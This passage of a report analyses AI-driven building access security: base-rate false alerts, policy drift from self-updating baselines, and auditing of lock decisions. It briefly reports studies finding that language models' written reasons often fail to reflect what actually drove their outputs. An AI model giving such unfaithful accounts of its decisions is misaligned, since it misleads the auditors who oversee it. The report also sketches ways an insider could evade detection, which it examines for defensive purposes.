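Even if the platform caught every incident, only one alert in 201 would be real, up from one in 223. For half the alerts to be real, the platform could wrongly flag only about one in 222,000 harmless events. One incident every ten days is also a high rate for an office. With one a year, about one alert in 8,100 would be real.

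As with the video models, a test with many attacks would hide the problem. If one event in 20 were malicious, roughly the rate at which Cheh inserted intrusions, the same detector would have a precision of 98%. A buyer who sees a precision figure should therefore ask what share of the test events were real incidents.

Scoring each person once a day, rather than scoring every badge event, reduces false alerts only if the score uses the whole day's pattern to explain individual oddities. Otherwise, producing 2,000 staff scores instead of 20,000 event scores doesn't help, because each person's day contains about ten events. If each event has an independent 0.1% chance of looking suspicious, about 1% of staff, or 20 people, will have at least one such event on any given day. A score that does use the whole day's pattern usually arrives too late to stop anyone at a door.

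An owner can check the false-alert figure in this calculation fairly quickly by investigating every alert for a week or two. The 90% detection rate is much harder to check, because one incident every ten days gives fewer than 40 cases a year, and nobody learns of missed incidents unless they come to light in some other way.

### Ordinary reasons for unusual badge events

The 20 false alerts a day are an average. Many innocent causes affect dozens of people at once, so an owner should expect quiet weeks and then a morning with hundreds of alerts.

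Shift changes can cause false alerts. If 40 evening cleaners move to an early morning shift, their first day could produce several hundred badge events at new hours. Cheh looked at working hours in the railway data and decided not to use them. One employee appeared to have three different shifts, some of which overlapped, and switched between them irregularly. Leaving out the time of day avoids false alerts from such changes, but the model then cannot flag a visit to a familiar room at 3 a.m. A baseline that keeps updating will eventually treat a new shift as normal, but this creates other problems.

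New employees have no access history to compare against. Aronsson and Bengtsson suggest using a new cardholder's access permissions to narrow the choice to two of their four groups. If nobody knows whether the person works nights, the software can pick one of the two at random and correct the choice later. Until it does, a night worker placed in the day group may set off an alert on every shift. Promotions and transfers cause similar trouble. In the Chalmers data, 73 of the 671 cardholders changed access category at some point, nearly all because they gained access to more doors.

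Holidays can cause false alerts if the training period included no similar days. Poh and colleagues trained their model on April, May and June, so it had no examples of an office in late December. The few people who come in then may stand out only because everyone else is away. A long absence also makes the first badge event afterwards unusual, as with the cardholder who had been away for 558 days.

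Building works can cause false alerts by forcing people to take new routes, because the baseline was learned from the old ones. Suppose contractors close the main staircase and 300 employees reach their desks through the loading bay instead. If the model treats each employee's route as unusual, it produces 300 false alerts on the first morning, as many as the example building would otherwise have in 15 days.

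Cheh, Thakore and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Physical Access Logs to Identify Tailgating*, point out that door logs do not represent all human movement, because card readers fail and people hold doors open for others. At the Chalmers site, doors sometimes stayed unlocked for unknown periods, so anyone could walk in without using a card. That person's next badge event would look like the start of an unusual route.

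An odd event can also distort the scores of the normal events that follow. In one version of her railway model, Cheh scored a whole route by multiplying the probabilities of successive movements. After one very unlikely step the score stayed low, so the software would have flagged a person even after they had returned to a familiar path. Cheh corrected this by averaging over the length of the route and restarting the calculation after an anomaly. A system without such a correction may send the guard several alerts about one wrong turn.

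### Small groups receive more of the false alerts

An overall false-positive rate of 0.1% does not mean that everyone faces the same chance of an alert. Suppose that 1,960 of the 2,000 staff in the example building work ordinary office hours, and the platform wrongly flags 0.05% of their badge events. The other 40 are night cleaners and technicians, and for them the rate is 2.5%. With ten badge events each, the figures are:

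| Group | Badge events a day | False alerts a day | Average time between false alerts for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,960 office staff | 19,600 | 9.8 | 200 days |
| 40 night staff | 400 | 10 | 4 days |

In this hypothetical example, the overall false alert rate is still 0.1%, but the night staff, who make up 2% of all staff, account for half of the false alerts. Measured rates by group are hard to find, but the mechanism is well understood. Training reduces the total error across all events, and the night staff contribute only one event in 50, so learning their routines reduces that total very little.

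Training methods that tolerate contaminated data can increase false alerts. Aronsson and Bengtsson chose an error measure that gives less weight to extreme cases, to keep the network from learning from any intrusions hidden in the training data. This is sensible, but the software cannot distinguish a rare intrusion from a rare but legitimate routine, so it will tend to neglect both in training.

Putting people with unusual routines in a separate group helps if there are enough of them. Some of the eight groups in Poh and colleagues' data consisted of people who worked early morning and late-night shifts. However, their method depends on correct job titles and departments, and they acknowledge that many people's records did not list these clearly. Contractors and temporary workers are probably the most likely to have incomplete records. In the Chalmers thesis, the smallest group, with 52 people,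 contained two visibly separate clusters. Aronsson and Bengtsson combined them for simplicity, so two sets of people with different habits shared one baseline.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can spread false alerts more evenly. In the thesis, the thresholds for pairs of events were 0.41 and 0.49 in the two groups that worked more nights and weekends, compared with 0.27 and 0.32 in the daytime groups. The looser thresholds keep people with variable routines from triggering an alert every time their routine changes. They also let someone using a stolen card from one of these groups behave more strangely before the software reacts. An owner has to choose between bothering the night staff more often and watching their cards less closely, and should at least count alerts by group first.

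### Whether a second signal restores precision

Vendors can reply that no serious platform relies on badge data alone. A camera check of each alert could remove most of the false ones. Suppose the check dismisses 95% of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones. False alerts then fall from 20 a day to one, and real alerts fall from 0.09 a day to 0.0855. About one alert in 13 is real, compared with one in 223 before, but the platform catches 85.5% of incidents instead of 90%.

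That calculation assumes that the camera is equally good at clearing every kind of false alert, which is probably untrue. If a broken reader made an employee's route look strange, video of that employee walking in normally through the front door shows that the alert was false. But if the alert is about someone working unusually late, video of them in a corridor at that hour only confirms what the badge record already showed.

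Suppose that ten of the 20 false alerts come from gaps in the record, and the camera check clears 95% of those. The other ten come from people who really are doing something unusual, and the check clears only 20% of them. This leaves 8.5 false alerts a day, and about one alert in 100 is real. The camera check has halved the guard's work, but most of the expected improvement is lost.

Adding more records of the same movement helps even less. In the Oslo scenario of Mavroeidis and colleagues, one missing entry caused two alerts. Records that give harmless reasons for unusual movements, such as the delivery bookings at the loading bay, are more useful. Cheh used a log in this way for the railway's maintenance staff, whose movements were too irregular for the basic model. If the log showed that a device in a room had failed, the software treated a visit there as expected, even when the movement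 model had flagged it. A duty roster could do the same for shift changes, a start date for new employees, and a works schedule for closed staircases. None of these requires a better model of human behaviour, but somebody has to connect the records to the platform and keep them correct.

About 29% of the people in the railway data had records of clocking in or out, but all except four of them did so inconsistently. A platform that relied on those records to explain odd hours would have flagged people for forgetting to clock in. An insider could also exploit a platform that clears alerts automatically when it finds an explanation. In Cheh's design, a technician could cause a fault in an equipment room and then enter it without raising an alert.

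## How learning changes security policy without a recorded decision

A platform that keeps learning can stop raising false alerts about a new shift or a closed staircase as it comes to treat the new routine as normal, but this also changes what it will react to. A building's effective policy is the rules, thresholds and permissions that determine in practice who gets in and what triggers a response, including the learned baseline. Policy drift is a change in the effective policy that nobody decided on or recorded as a change, even though the written policy may stay the same.

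Security policy can drift in four ways. The platform's baseline of normal behaviour can absorb new behaviour, the platform can learn from dismissed alerts to suppress a whole class of events, a vendor's update can change the model or its thresholds, and the platform can itself widen or narrow people's permissions. There is little direct evidence about any of these in buildings. A search of research preprints found no study of drift in building badge data and no documented case of policy drift causing a building's security to fail. The search did not cover news or incident reports, so a case may well exist. Most measurements of drift come from computer security and IT operations, where similar models learn normal behaviour from logs.

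### Leaving two minutes later every day

A simple baseline that updates itself is a running average:

baseline(t) = (1 − a) × baseline(t−1) + a × x(t)

Here x(t) is the time an employee leaves on day t, and a is the weight of the newest day. With a = 0.05, each new day counts for 5% of the baseline. Suppose the platform raises an alert when someone leaves more than 60 minutes earlier or later than the previous day's baseline.

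An employee who has always left at 5:30 p.m. starts leaving two minutes later each working day. This widens the gap between the leaving time and the baseline, but each day the baseline closes 5% of that gap. The gap levels off near 40 minutes, where 5% is about the two minutes the employee adds each day, so it never reaches 60 minutes.

| Working day | Leaving time | Previous day's baseline | Gap |
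|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5:50 p.m. | 5:34 p.m. | 16 minutes |
| 30 | 6:30 p.m. | 5:59 p.m. | 31 minutes |
| 60 | 7:30 p.m. | 6:52 p.m. | 38 minutes |
| 90 | 8:30 p.m. | 7:50 p.m. | 40 minutes |

After 90 days the employee leaves three hours later than before, and the platform has not raised a single alert. If the same person had switched from leaving at 5:30 to leaving at 8:30 in a single day, the gap would have been 180 minutes and the platform would have alerted on each of the first 22 working days. The alerts would then have stopped because the baseline would have moved to within an hour of the new departure time, so ignoring them would have had the same effect as approving the change.

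The fastest steady shift that never triggers an alert is *a* times the tolerance, here 0.05 × 60 minutes, or three minutes a day. Lowering *a* to 0.01 cuts this to 36 seconds a day, or 54 minutes over 90 days. But a legitimate overnight move to a shift three hours later would then cause alerts for 110 working days instead of 22. No value of *a* solves the problem, because the formula doesn't include why someone's hours changed. The reason is usually harmless, such as a growing workload, but an insider who wanted the office to himself in the evening could produce the same record on purpose.

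*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of intrusion detection on computers, explains why it is hard to protect a baseline by updating it only with harmless events. Software that could reliably identify those events would already have solved the detection problem. Without that ability, it may learn from an attack. The study's system marks activity as suspicious if it is connected to something suspicious, and stores only unmarked activity as harmless examples to relearn from. In five of six test datasets, no part of an attack entered that store. In the sixth, the log lacked the records of one program starting another, so the marks could not spread, and the system stored 12 items from the attack as harmless. Door logs have similar gaps because some entries and exits go unrecorded.

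A mistake of this kind can also lead to more. *MemStream* (2021) describes how one anomaly that enters a detector's memory of normal data can let in similar ones, until anomalies have replaced all the normal examples. In a building, this might start with a side door that one employee props open. Each time the system adds the open door to its baseline, the next occurrence looks less unusual.

Some vendors present the lack of human involvement as an advantage. icetana's *Self-Learning AI vs Rule-Based Video Analytics* (2026) describes video software that builds a baseline for every camera within a week and then updates it with "no reconfiguration step". The company says "nobody" maintains the detection logic over time because the AI manages it. This saves a technician's time, but it also removes the step at which someone would have noticed the policy changing.

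### Dismissals that turn into a rule

Guards dismiss most alerts, and a platform can learn from those dismissals too. Suppose one door in the example building raises 50 alerts a week, or 2,600 a year, and only one alert a year is real. The platform suppresses any class of alert once guards have judged at least 100 alerts in that class and dismissed more than 99% of them.

If the first 100 alerts are harmless, suppression begins after two weeks. There is a 96% chance that the year's one real alert falls in the remaining 50 weeks, when no guard would receive it. If it comes in the first two weeks, a guard can catch it, but this delays suppression by only one alert. With one real alert among the first 100, the dismissal rate is exactly 99%, and one more harmless alert raises it to 100 out of 101, or 99.01%, at which point the platform suppresses the class.

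In many classes of alert, fewer than one in 100 is real, so a 99% threshold can suppress real alerts even when guards make no mistakes. The badge baseline with a 0.1% error rate produced one real alert in 223, so accurate guards would dismiss 99.6% of its alerts and the rule would switch it off entirely. At one minute each, 2,600 alerts take 43 hours a year. An owner could reasonably decide to give up one real alert at an unimportant door to save that time, but learned suppression stops the alerts without anyone making that decision.

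The mistake is also hard to correct. Once the platform suppresses the alerts, no guard judges whether they were real, so the platform receives no new labels. Its record for the door stays at 100 dismissals out of 100, so it keeps suppressing the alerts. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output determines which data it can learn from later. A theft discovered the next morning could supply the missing label, but only if an investigator connects it to the suppressed alert. The monthly figures look better in the meantime because there are fewer alerts and a higher share of the rest are real.

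In one product for computer networks, dismissing a single alert can affect many later ones. Splunk's *Reduce False Alerts* describes a model that turns each alert's text into a list of numbers and compares it with alerts that analysts have already marked as false. Every night, it flags new alerts whose similarity to one of these exceeds a threshold, 0.99 by default. In a two-week demonstration, an analyst marked one alert as false on the first day, and the model later flagged 37 of the 49 alerts in the same category. All 49 were artificial and Splunk treated them all as false, so the demonstration can't show whether the model would also have flagged a real attack.

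Splunk's design keeps the flagged alerts visible, so an analyst can still find a mistake. The model learns when an analyst marks an alert as false but not when the analyst removes the mark, so somebody has to undo the automatic flags by hand.

Building security products also learn from guards' verdicts. The camera maker Avigilon says operators' feedback trains its devices to tell real events from false ones without making them less sensitive. In *AI agent for physical access control automation* (2026), the vendor visionplatform.ai makes a similar claim about access control. Both may be right, but a drop in alerts can't confirm either claim, because the software may have stopped reporting a class of events.

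Alerts can go without human labels even when a system does not learn from dismissals. Barra (2026), in *What's New in Ambient Access Intelligence*, claims that at the software company ServiceNow, Ambient.ai's video check processed more than 240,000 door alerts and cleared 94% automatically. That leaves about 225,600 alerts with no human verdict, unless someone later reviewed a sample. Barra, who works for Ambient.ai, does not say how many of them were real events.

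### Updates that change what a score means

A vendor's update can change a building's security policy without changing any settings. In the loading-bay example, the platform messages the guard at a score of 0.3 and locks the corridor at 0.7. Suppose a new model scores every event 0.05 higher than the old one. Events that the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.70 used to trigger only a message, but now they lock the corridor. A security manager would not discover this by checking the thresholds, because they are still 0.3 and 0.7.

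Security policy can change without a new model. Tests by Borodin and colleagues showed that the wording of a model's instruction can greatly affect its accuracy, and a vendor could edit that wording without considering the edit an update.

The search found no documented case in which an update caused policy drift in a building. The nearest example dates from 2011, when IPVM's *Agent Vi's 4.0 Analytics and Auto Calibration Examined* described an upgrade to video analytics that added automatic masking of repetitive movement, such as swaying branches. The software learned what movement was normal in each part of the picture and took two to four minutes to adjust to a new area. The vendor said the software could still detect people moving in front of the branches, but IPVM, a publication that tests surveillance equipment, had not tested this. The upgrade also introduced an automatic calibration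 lasting 30 to 90 minutes, during which the software raised no alerts.

The vendor announced these features, so a customer could have treated the upgrade as a policy decision. The policy would have drifted if a technician had installed the upgrade as routine maintenance and nobody responsible for security had asked what the cameras would now ignore.

### Permissions that the platform changes itself

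So far the platform has changed only what it reacts to, but it could also change who may open which door. *System and method for insider threat detection* (Khurana, Guralnik and Shanley, 2014), a patent assigned to Honeywell, describes such a design. The system learns expected behaviour from computer and door records, looks for combinations of suspicious events, and alerts a security analyst.

The patent then claims "dynamic modification of access control policies" based on those alerts. The modifications can broaden or narrow permissions, and they include short-term limits that still let the person do some of their job. In one claim, the user makes the changes, which would not be drift if the system recorded them. But according to the description, the system can also modify policies automatically in some cases, for example by imposing predetermined restrictions based on the severity of the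 threat.

The patent's main scenario concerns an insider who uses colleagues' computers to leak documents. The system responds by tightening access in three steps. It requires new passwords after a cluster of failed logins in one area, asks for additional proof of identity if it infers that a computer's owner is away from the desk, and later restricts the most suspicious people. The patent gives no test results and doesn't show that anyone built or installed the system. It does provide for "proofs of access" that explain why the system let someone in.

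More recent marketing describes similar functions. *AI agent for physical access control automation* says AI can tighten access when an area becomes high risk and keep the restriction "until a human clears the situation". It also describes agents that update access policies when an incident requires a temporary exception. The article names no customer that uses either function.

Widening permissions is probably more dangerous than narrowing them, because people don't complain about gaining access. An employee who loses access to a room will usually call the security desk within a day, but one who gains access may not notice. If he starts using the room, his badge events become part of the baseline and make the permission look justified. Narrowing can also reinforce itself. If the platform removes access to an archive that someone visits once a year, later records will show no visits by that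 person, which makes the removal look justified.

### Why freezing everything is not the answer

An owner could prevent many unrecorded policy changes by switching off learning, but the model would then become less accurate under concept drift, a change over time in the data it receives. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) explains that, without adaptation, a lasting change in operating conditions can cause persistent false alerts.

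In *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2023) compared frozen and retrained detectors on 67 records of internet traffic at Yahoo, each one to two months long. A frozen autoencoder had a precision of 0.38 and found 49% of the anomalies. Retraining it every week on the newest data raised its precision to 0.46 and the share of anomalies it found to 59%. Retraining therefore reduced both false alarms and missed anomalies, whereas changing the detection threshold normally reduces one and increases the other.

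But adaptation doesn't help every model. In the same study, a simpler statistical detector's precision fell from 0.28 to 0.17 when the researchers replaced old data with new. Ying and colleagues found that continual learning without their safeguards produced an average of 340 false alerts per dataset, at a precision of 1.8%, while their complete system averaged 6.7 false alerts. One reason for the safeguards is that a model can forget older patterns as it learns new ones. In a building, a baseline that has adapted to a quiet summer may raise alerts about ordinary days in September.

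These studies used computer data, and their results may not apply to badge records. They still make a permanently frozen baseline hard to defend, because guards who receive hundreds of alerts based on outdated patterns will also miss real events. An owner needs a way to let the platform adapt and still find out when the policy has changed.

### Remedies, and what each can catch

This section compares five remedies. The search found no trial of them in a building, so the figures below are calculated from the earlier examples.

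| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned baselines | The platform keeps dated copies of baselines and models, so that someone can compare or restore them | Nobody learns of a change without looking |
| Fixed reference copy | An approved baseline stays frozen, and the platform reports when the live one has moved too far from it | The copy goes stale and needs renewal |
| Approval of threshold changes | A named person accepts or rejects each change before it takes effect | Approval becomes automatic if there are hundreds of changes |
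| Random review of suppressed events | A guard judges a sample of what the platform suppressed | A small sample will probably miss a rare event |
| Expiry dates | A suppression or permission change lapses unless someone renews it | Nuisance alerts return for a while |

Keeping a fixed copy of the approved baseline is the most direct way to detect the drift caused by the employee who leaves two minutes later each day. If the platform notified the security manager when the live baseline had moved more than 60 minutes from the approved one, it would do so on day 48, when the employee leaves at 7:06 p.m. and the drift is half complete. The manager could then ask the employee's department whether the new hours are expected, and the guard would receive no extra alerts.

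The choice of reference days can greatly change how many false alerts an intrusion detector raises. The detector KAIROS judges how rare an event is by comparing it with a few reference days. When Ying and colleagues tested it, it raised one false alert with 3 to 5 April as the reference and 95 with 2 to 4 April. They developed a competing system, but the warning is reasonable. An owner should take the reference from several months, including some unusual weeks, rather than from the week the installer finished.

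A person can approve each vendor update and each change to a suppression rule or threshold, because there are few of them. Baselines change too often for this, since a platform that updates 2,000 of them a day would need 2,000 daily approvals. Comparing baselines with a reference copy limits approvals to the few that have moved a long way. Wani, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) propose something similar for computer logs in *Data Drift Monitoring for Log Anomaly Detection Pipelines*. Their statistical test identifies when a model of normal activity needs retraining, and people then take part in updating it. However, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found in tests that retraining on a schedule generally worked better than retraining only when software detected drift. A schedule also gives the approver a fixed date.

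Mass changes are hard for any approver to review. Security Today's *Reducing Overall Costs* (2022) describes an unnamed software company that eliminated 30,000 false and nuisance alerts a month within a few weeks by "optimizing over 350 devices". Nobody could carefully review 350 separate changes in that time, but a preview of their effect would help. In an older Avigilon product, learned results took effect only after an operator uploaded them to the camera. According to Avigilon's *Excluding an alarm event from training data, Learned results*, the software first showed how many alerts the camera would generate with the new results. An approver would also need to know which past real events the new version would have missed.

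The same product had a simple form of versioning. Its manual lists a history of learned results and functions to delete them or restore the factory settings. According to Avigilon's *Learning from collected training data, Uploading learning results to a camera*, operators should discard the results if someone moves the camera, because they no longer fit the view. Rolling back to an earlier version may restore a baseline as outdated as one that was never updated.

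Random review is the only one of the five that continuously produces labels for suppressed events, but it takes more work than it seems. Reviewing 5% of the 2,600 alerts from the example door means judging 130 a year, and the sample has only a 5% chance of including the single real one. If all 130 prove harmless, the owner can be about 95% confident that at most 60 or so of the 2,600 were real. A review of this size would expose a rule that suppresses dozens of real events, but not one that suppresses a single break-in. With little extra work, the owner can add a second check by having an investigator search the suppressed alerts for the place and time of each discovered theft.

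If the suppression has an expiry date, guards label alerts in batches. If the suppression at the example door lapsed after 13 weeks and the guards then received two weeks of alerts, they would judge about 100 in each cycle. The door would be under human review for 2 of every 15 weeks, or 13% of the time. It would be sensible to have a technician inspect the door before anyone renews the rule, because repairing a faulty contact removes false alerts without hiding real ones. Barra claims that 34% of access points on a typical company campus have faults that cause repeated alerts, though this is a vendor's figure.

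For permissions, expiry is probably the most useful of the five. A restriction that lasts until a person clears it may stay for months if nobody is responsible for clearing it, and a temporary exception may become permanent unnoticed. Each should have an end date from the start. When it ends, the door should return to the last permission a named person approved, which may not be the one the platform had set just before the change.

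## What a record must contain for a decision to be audited

A door can return to the last permission a named person approved only if somebody stored both the permission and the name. Answering later questions about the platform's decisions also depends on stored records. Suppose that six weeks after the loading bay delivery, the employee who stayed late for it complains that the inner corridor door locked in front of her and refused her card for nine minutes. An auditor, meaning anyone who reconstructs the decision afterwards, then has to find out why that door locked for her at that time.

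### The records that answer the question

The entries in the table are illustrative.

| Record | Entry for the loading bay | What remains unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Door open for 90 seconds, card used at 6:57 p.m., the video frames the model processed | Whether a sensor, the card reader or the camera model was wrong |
| Clock times | Each device's own time and its measured error | Which event came first |
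| Model and baseline version | Detector 4.2, baseline from the previous night | Whether an update or drift changed the result |
| Score and threshold | 0.75 against 0.70 | How close the decision was |
| Rule or prompt in force | "After 6 p.m., lock the inner corridor at or above the threshold" | Whether the platform followed its policy |
| Command sent | Lock the corridor door, 7:00:10 p.m., and the account that sent it | Whether the software, a guard or another system locked the door |
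| Confirmation | Bolt sensor reads "locked" at 7:00:11 p.m. | Whether the door obeyed |
| Human actions | The guard's name, release at 7:09 p.m., "courier visible on video" | Who intervened, and why |

If the platform uses an AI agent, the inputs also include every record the agent looked up and what it found, because the same search may return something else six weeks later. They include failed searches too. If the agent got an error message when it tried to open the delivery bookings, that error may fully explain its decision. A decision to clear an alert needs the same records as a lock command.

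Security Today's *Pragmatism, Productivity, and the Push for Accountability in 2025-2026* predicts that access software will assemble an "evidence pack" for the person who approves a request, containing the applicable policies, the person's permission history, times, places and any anomalies. The article is an opinion piece and gives no test results. But if the platform stored the pack exactly as the approver saw it, an auditor could later establish what information the approver had.

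### One missing entry, two explanations

Suppose every entry in the table survives except the video, which the recorder overwrote after 30 days. The remaining entries would fit two explanations. The courier's box may have partly hidden him, causing the camera model to misclassify him as an intruder. Or a second person may have slipped in behind the courier, and the locked corridor kept that person out of the building.

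The remaining entries are the same in both cases, and the guard's note about the courier fits both. If the first explanation is right, the owner should connect the delivery bookings to the platform or raise the threshold, but if the second is right, raising the threshold would weaken a control that worked. In the earlier example, deliveries produced this combination of signals about 75 times as often as break-ins did, so the first explanation is much more likely. However, the employee wants to know what happened on one particular evening, which can't be determined from a base rate.

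### Why entries are missing

Recorders overwrite old footage with new footage, and complaints often arrive later than the owner expected. The other gaps come mostly from how building owners buy and run their equipment.

Several companies may hold parts of the record of a single decision. The badge event is in the access control database, the footage on the recorder, the score in the platform vendor's cloud and the fan command in the building automation system. Unless all four systems store a shared incident number, someone has to match the entries by time.

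An auditor can reconstruct the order of events only if the devices' clocks agree. Suppose the platform logged the lock command at 7:00:10, and the guard's console logged a click on "confirm threat" at 7:00:40. The software appears to have acted before the guard endorsed the result. But if the console's clock ran 45 seconds fast, the guard clicked at 6:59:55, and a person had approved the lock before the command was issued. Synchronising clocks over the network is routine, but the clock in an isolated door controller may drift for months. The log should therefore record when each device last synchronised and how far off its clock was.

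A version number is of little use if the vendor has since deleted that version. A platform vendor that rents a model from another company may not control when the model changes. An owner can ask in the contract for notice of each change and for access to old versions for as long as disputes are likely. If the vendor refuses, the owner can at least store every intermediate output, such as the labels and their confidence scores.

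When guards share a login, the log doesn't identify who took each action. If three guards use an account called "desk1", the log shows that the account released the door at 7:09 but not which guard did it. KESQ's *School cameras may protect students. But who protects the footage?*, an article produced by the camera vendor Videoloft, warns against camera systems in which many people share one login and nobody can tell who viewed what. Guards share logins because logging in and out at each handover takes time, so a card reader at the console would probably help more than another written rule.

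Disputes about who knew what do occur, as the conflicting accounts of a false gun detection at Kenwood High School in Maryland illustrate.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Even a complete log records only what happened, such as a score of 0.75, and not why the signals produced that score. Anyone can redo the multiplication for the simple formula at the loading bay, but a neural network may have millions of weights, and printing out its arithmetic would not help an auditor understand the score.

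Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs instead. SHAP, the method that one security expert reviewed for the Chalmers thesis, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. The three signals at the loading bay can be added in six orders. The camera signal raises the probability of a break-in from 0.1% to 1% if it is added first, and from 23% to 75% if it is added after the door and the badge. Averaged over the six orders, the camera contributes 22.0 percentage points, the badge 25.4 and the door 27.5. Together with the initial 0.1%, these contributions add up to 75%.

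These numbers show that no single signal dominated, but not that one delivery caused all three signals. SHAP describes how the model calculated the score, including the model's false assumption that the signals are independent, so it divides the score among the signals even when the score is wrong.

SHAP attributions also depend on what the method substitutes for an input it leaves out. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders, so practical versions of SHAP often have to estimate the average over them. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) caution in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that attributions may misrepresent how a model reached its output.

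For a complaint, asking what would have happened without one of the signals is often more useful. Without the camera signal, the score would have been 0.23, too low for the system even to message the guard. The employee can understand that answer and dispute it, for example by pointing out that the camera faces a stack of boxes every Tuesday.

### A language model's written reason

A language model can generate a sentence explaining its decision, such as "The person is holding a tool and avoiding the camera." This explanation is another output of the model and may not reflect what produced the decision, even though it looks more informative than a list of percentages.

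*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested whether the explanations of eight open models reflected what affected their answers, using more than 5,300 pairs of images that differed by a single object. For each pair, the researchers measured how much removing the object shifted the model's answer probabilities and whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. Faithful explanations would mention an object more often when removing it caused a large shift.

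The models' explanations only weakly reflected which objects affected their answers. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the average correlations on the two datasets were 0.20 and 0.13 when models reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first and explained afterwards. Some explanations left out an object whose removal changed the answer a great deal, and others mentioned one whose removal hardly changed it.

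The test used general image questions rather than security footage, and software made the edits. In a manual check of 141 cases, 88% of the edits and their descriptions were correct. The models were fairly small, and larger commercial ones may do better.

The same explanations averaged 0.90 to 0.95 in a simpler pass-or-fail test, because an explanation could fail only if the model's top answer changed, which was rare. A buyer told that explanations are "95% consistent" should ask the vendor how it measured consistency.

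Balasubramanian and colleagues added irrelevant cues, such as a thicker box around one object, to 100 questions about which of two marked objects was closer to the camera. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned the cues that swayed them far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the models trained this way mentioned cues in the image less often than cues in the text. Many security products draw a box around a detected person. If a small detector passes such an image to a larger model, the box could influence the larger model's decision without appearing in its stated reason.

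Similar problems occur in text-only models. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written reasoning. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out that a vision-language model can reach the right answer through steps that describe things the image does not contain. They use other models to check these descriptions against the image. An auditor can do the same by eye if the frames still exist. If the stated reason mentions a tool but the frames show only a box, the reason is wrong.

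A written reason that fits the picture may still not be what drove the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) concludes that written reasoning is often more useful for rejecting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones. One useful warning sign, according to Balasubramanian and colleagues, is reasoning that leads towards one answer and then abruptly switches to another. The platform should therefore store written reasons, but label them as model output and never accept one in place of the score, the inputs or the rule.

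### What BACnet stores about a command

BACnet, the common protocol for building controls, can store where a command came from, but this feature is optional and normally identifies a device rather than a person. A draft addendum from ASHRAE, the American engineering society that publishes the standard, specifies that an object, such as a fan or a lock, has the relevant property, Value_Source, only if it supports the feature. According to CODESYS's *UNION_BACNET_VALUE_SOURCE (UNION)*, a reference page for programmers, the property contains either the network address of the device that made the request or a reference to a device or one of its objects.

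The Value_Source property shows the current source and keeps no history. A controllable object has 16 priority levels, and the command at the highest occupied level takes effect. In an official interpretation of the standard, ASHRAE (2024) quotes the rule that Value_Source follows the level in force. If every level is empty, the object returns to its default value and the source becomes "None". A separate list holds the source of the last command at each level, according to Elipse's software reference page *timeValue.valueSourceArray*. Each new command at a level overwrites the previous entry.

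The time stamp can mislead an auditor. Suppose the corridor lock is a BACnet object, and the platform locks it at 7:00 at priority level 10. At 7:09 the guard unlocks it from a separate workstation at level 8, which takes precedence because lower numbers have higher priority. At 7:20 the guard withdraws that command. The platform's old lock command takes effect again, so Value_Source switches back to the platform. Last_Command_Time now reads 7:20, because ASHRAE (2020) specifies that after a withdrawal it shows the time of the withdrawal, not of the command that is now active. Anyone who reads only these two properties will conclude that the platform sent the lock command at 7:20. Command_Time_Array still shows 7:00 for level 10 until the next command at that level.

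BACnet's audit log closes much of this gap where it is available. ASHRAE (2020) lists audit reporting and logging among the 2020 edition's new capabilities. Siemens' *Device Audit Logs* describes how the company's Desigo building software implements the log. An entry contains the time, the object, the property, the value before and after the change, the ID of the user responsible and a comment, which could hold the guard's reason.

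Siemens notes, however, that the operator must check that the device supports audit logs, make sure it has enough storage and choose how to collect the entries. Support can also be incomplete. Chipkin's *What the Audit Log Object Is* describes a commercial software package that includes the audit log object but lists the capture of filled-in audit records as future work. An owner should issue a test command and look for the entry rather than rely on a brochure's claim that a product "supports BACnet".

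Stronger device authentication does not show which person issued a command. A November 2024 addendum to the standard (ASHRAE, 2024) adds a way for devices to prove their identity and for a controller to accept some commands only from authorised devices. One of the standard permissions is "override", which covers taking an object out of service or issuing commands at priorities that limit normal control. However, the identity is the device's number. If a guard clicks "lock" on the platform's console and the command goes through the platform's server, the controller receives the same proven identity as when the software locks the door by itself. An auditor can tell the two apart only from the platform's own log or from a user ID that the platform passes on.

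### Door logs, and how to detect altered records

An access control log typically shows which card a reader accepted or refused, at which door and when. This leaves out much of what an auditor needs. Most entries in the Chalmers log, for example, did not identify a person. An entry marked only "refused" could mean that the card had expired, the employee had lost permission, or a lockdown was in force. The log should include the reason for the refusal and the version of the permissions that the controller used.

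An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. A guard who cleared a real alert, or a vendor whose software did, might prefer a different record. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable by linking the entries with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all:

fingerprint(n) = H(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

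If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But a person with full control of the log could recalculate all of them. To guard against this, the owner can send the latest fingerprint every day to someone outside the building, such as an insurer or an external auditor. Then only changes to entries made since the last delivery could go undetected.

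The chain proves that entries have not changed since the platform wrote them, but not that they were correct. If the door controller's clock was four minutes slow, the log records the wrong time. The chain also can't reveal an event that the platform never logged, although comparing the platform's log with the door controller's might.

### Replay, sampling and outside auditors

Replaying a decision means running the stored inputs through the stored model version again. If the score comes out at 0.75, the auditor can change one input at a time and see which changes would have kept the door open. This tests the model directly instead of relying on its description of itself. Replay requires exact copies of the inputs. In the 2026 object-removal tests, one model changed its top answer for 3.6% of 500 images when the editing software had re-created the picture without removing anything. When the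 model reasoned first, the figure was 8%. A compressed copy of the loading-bay footage might also change the score. Some language models give different answers to identical inputs, so an auditor may need to repeat the run many times and report how often the door would have locked.

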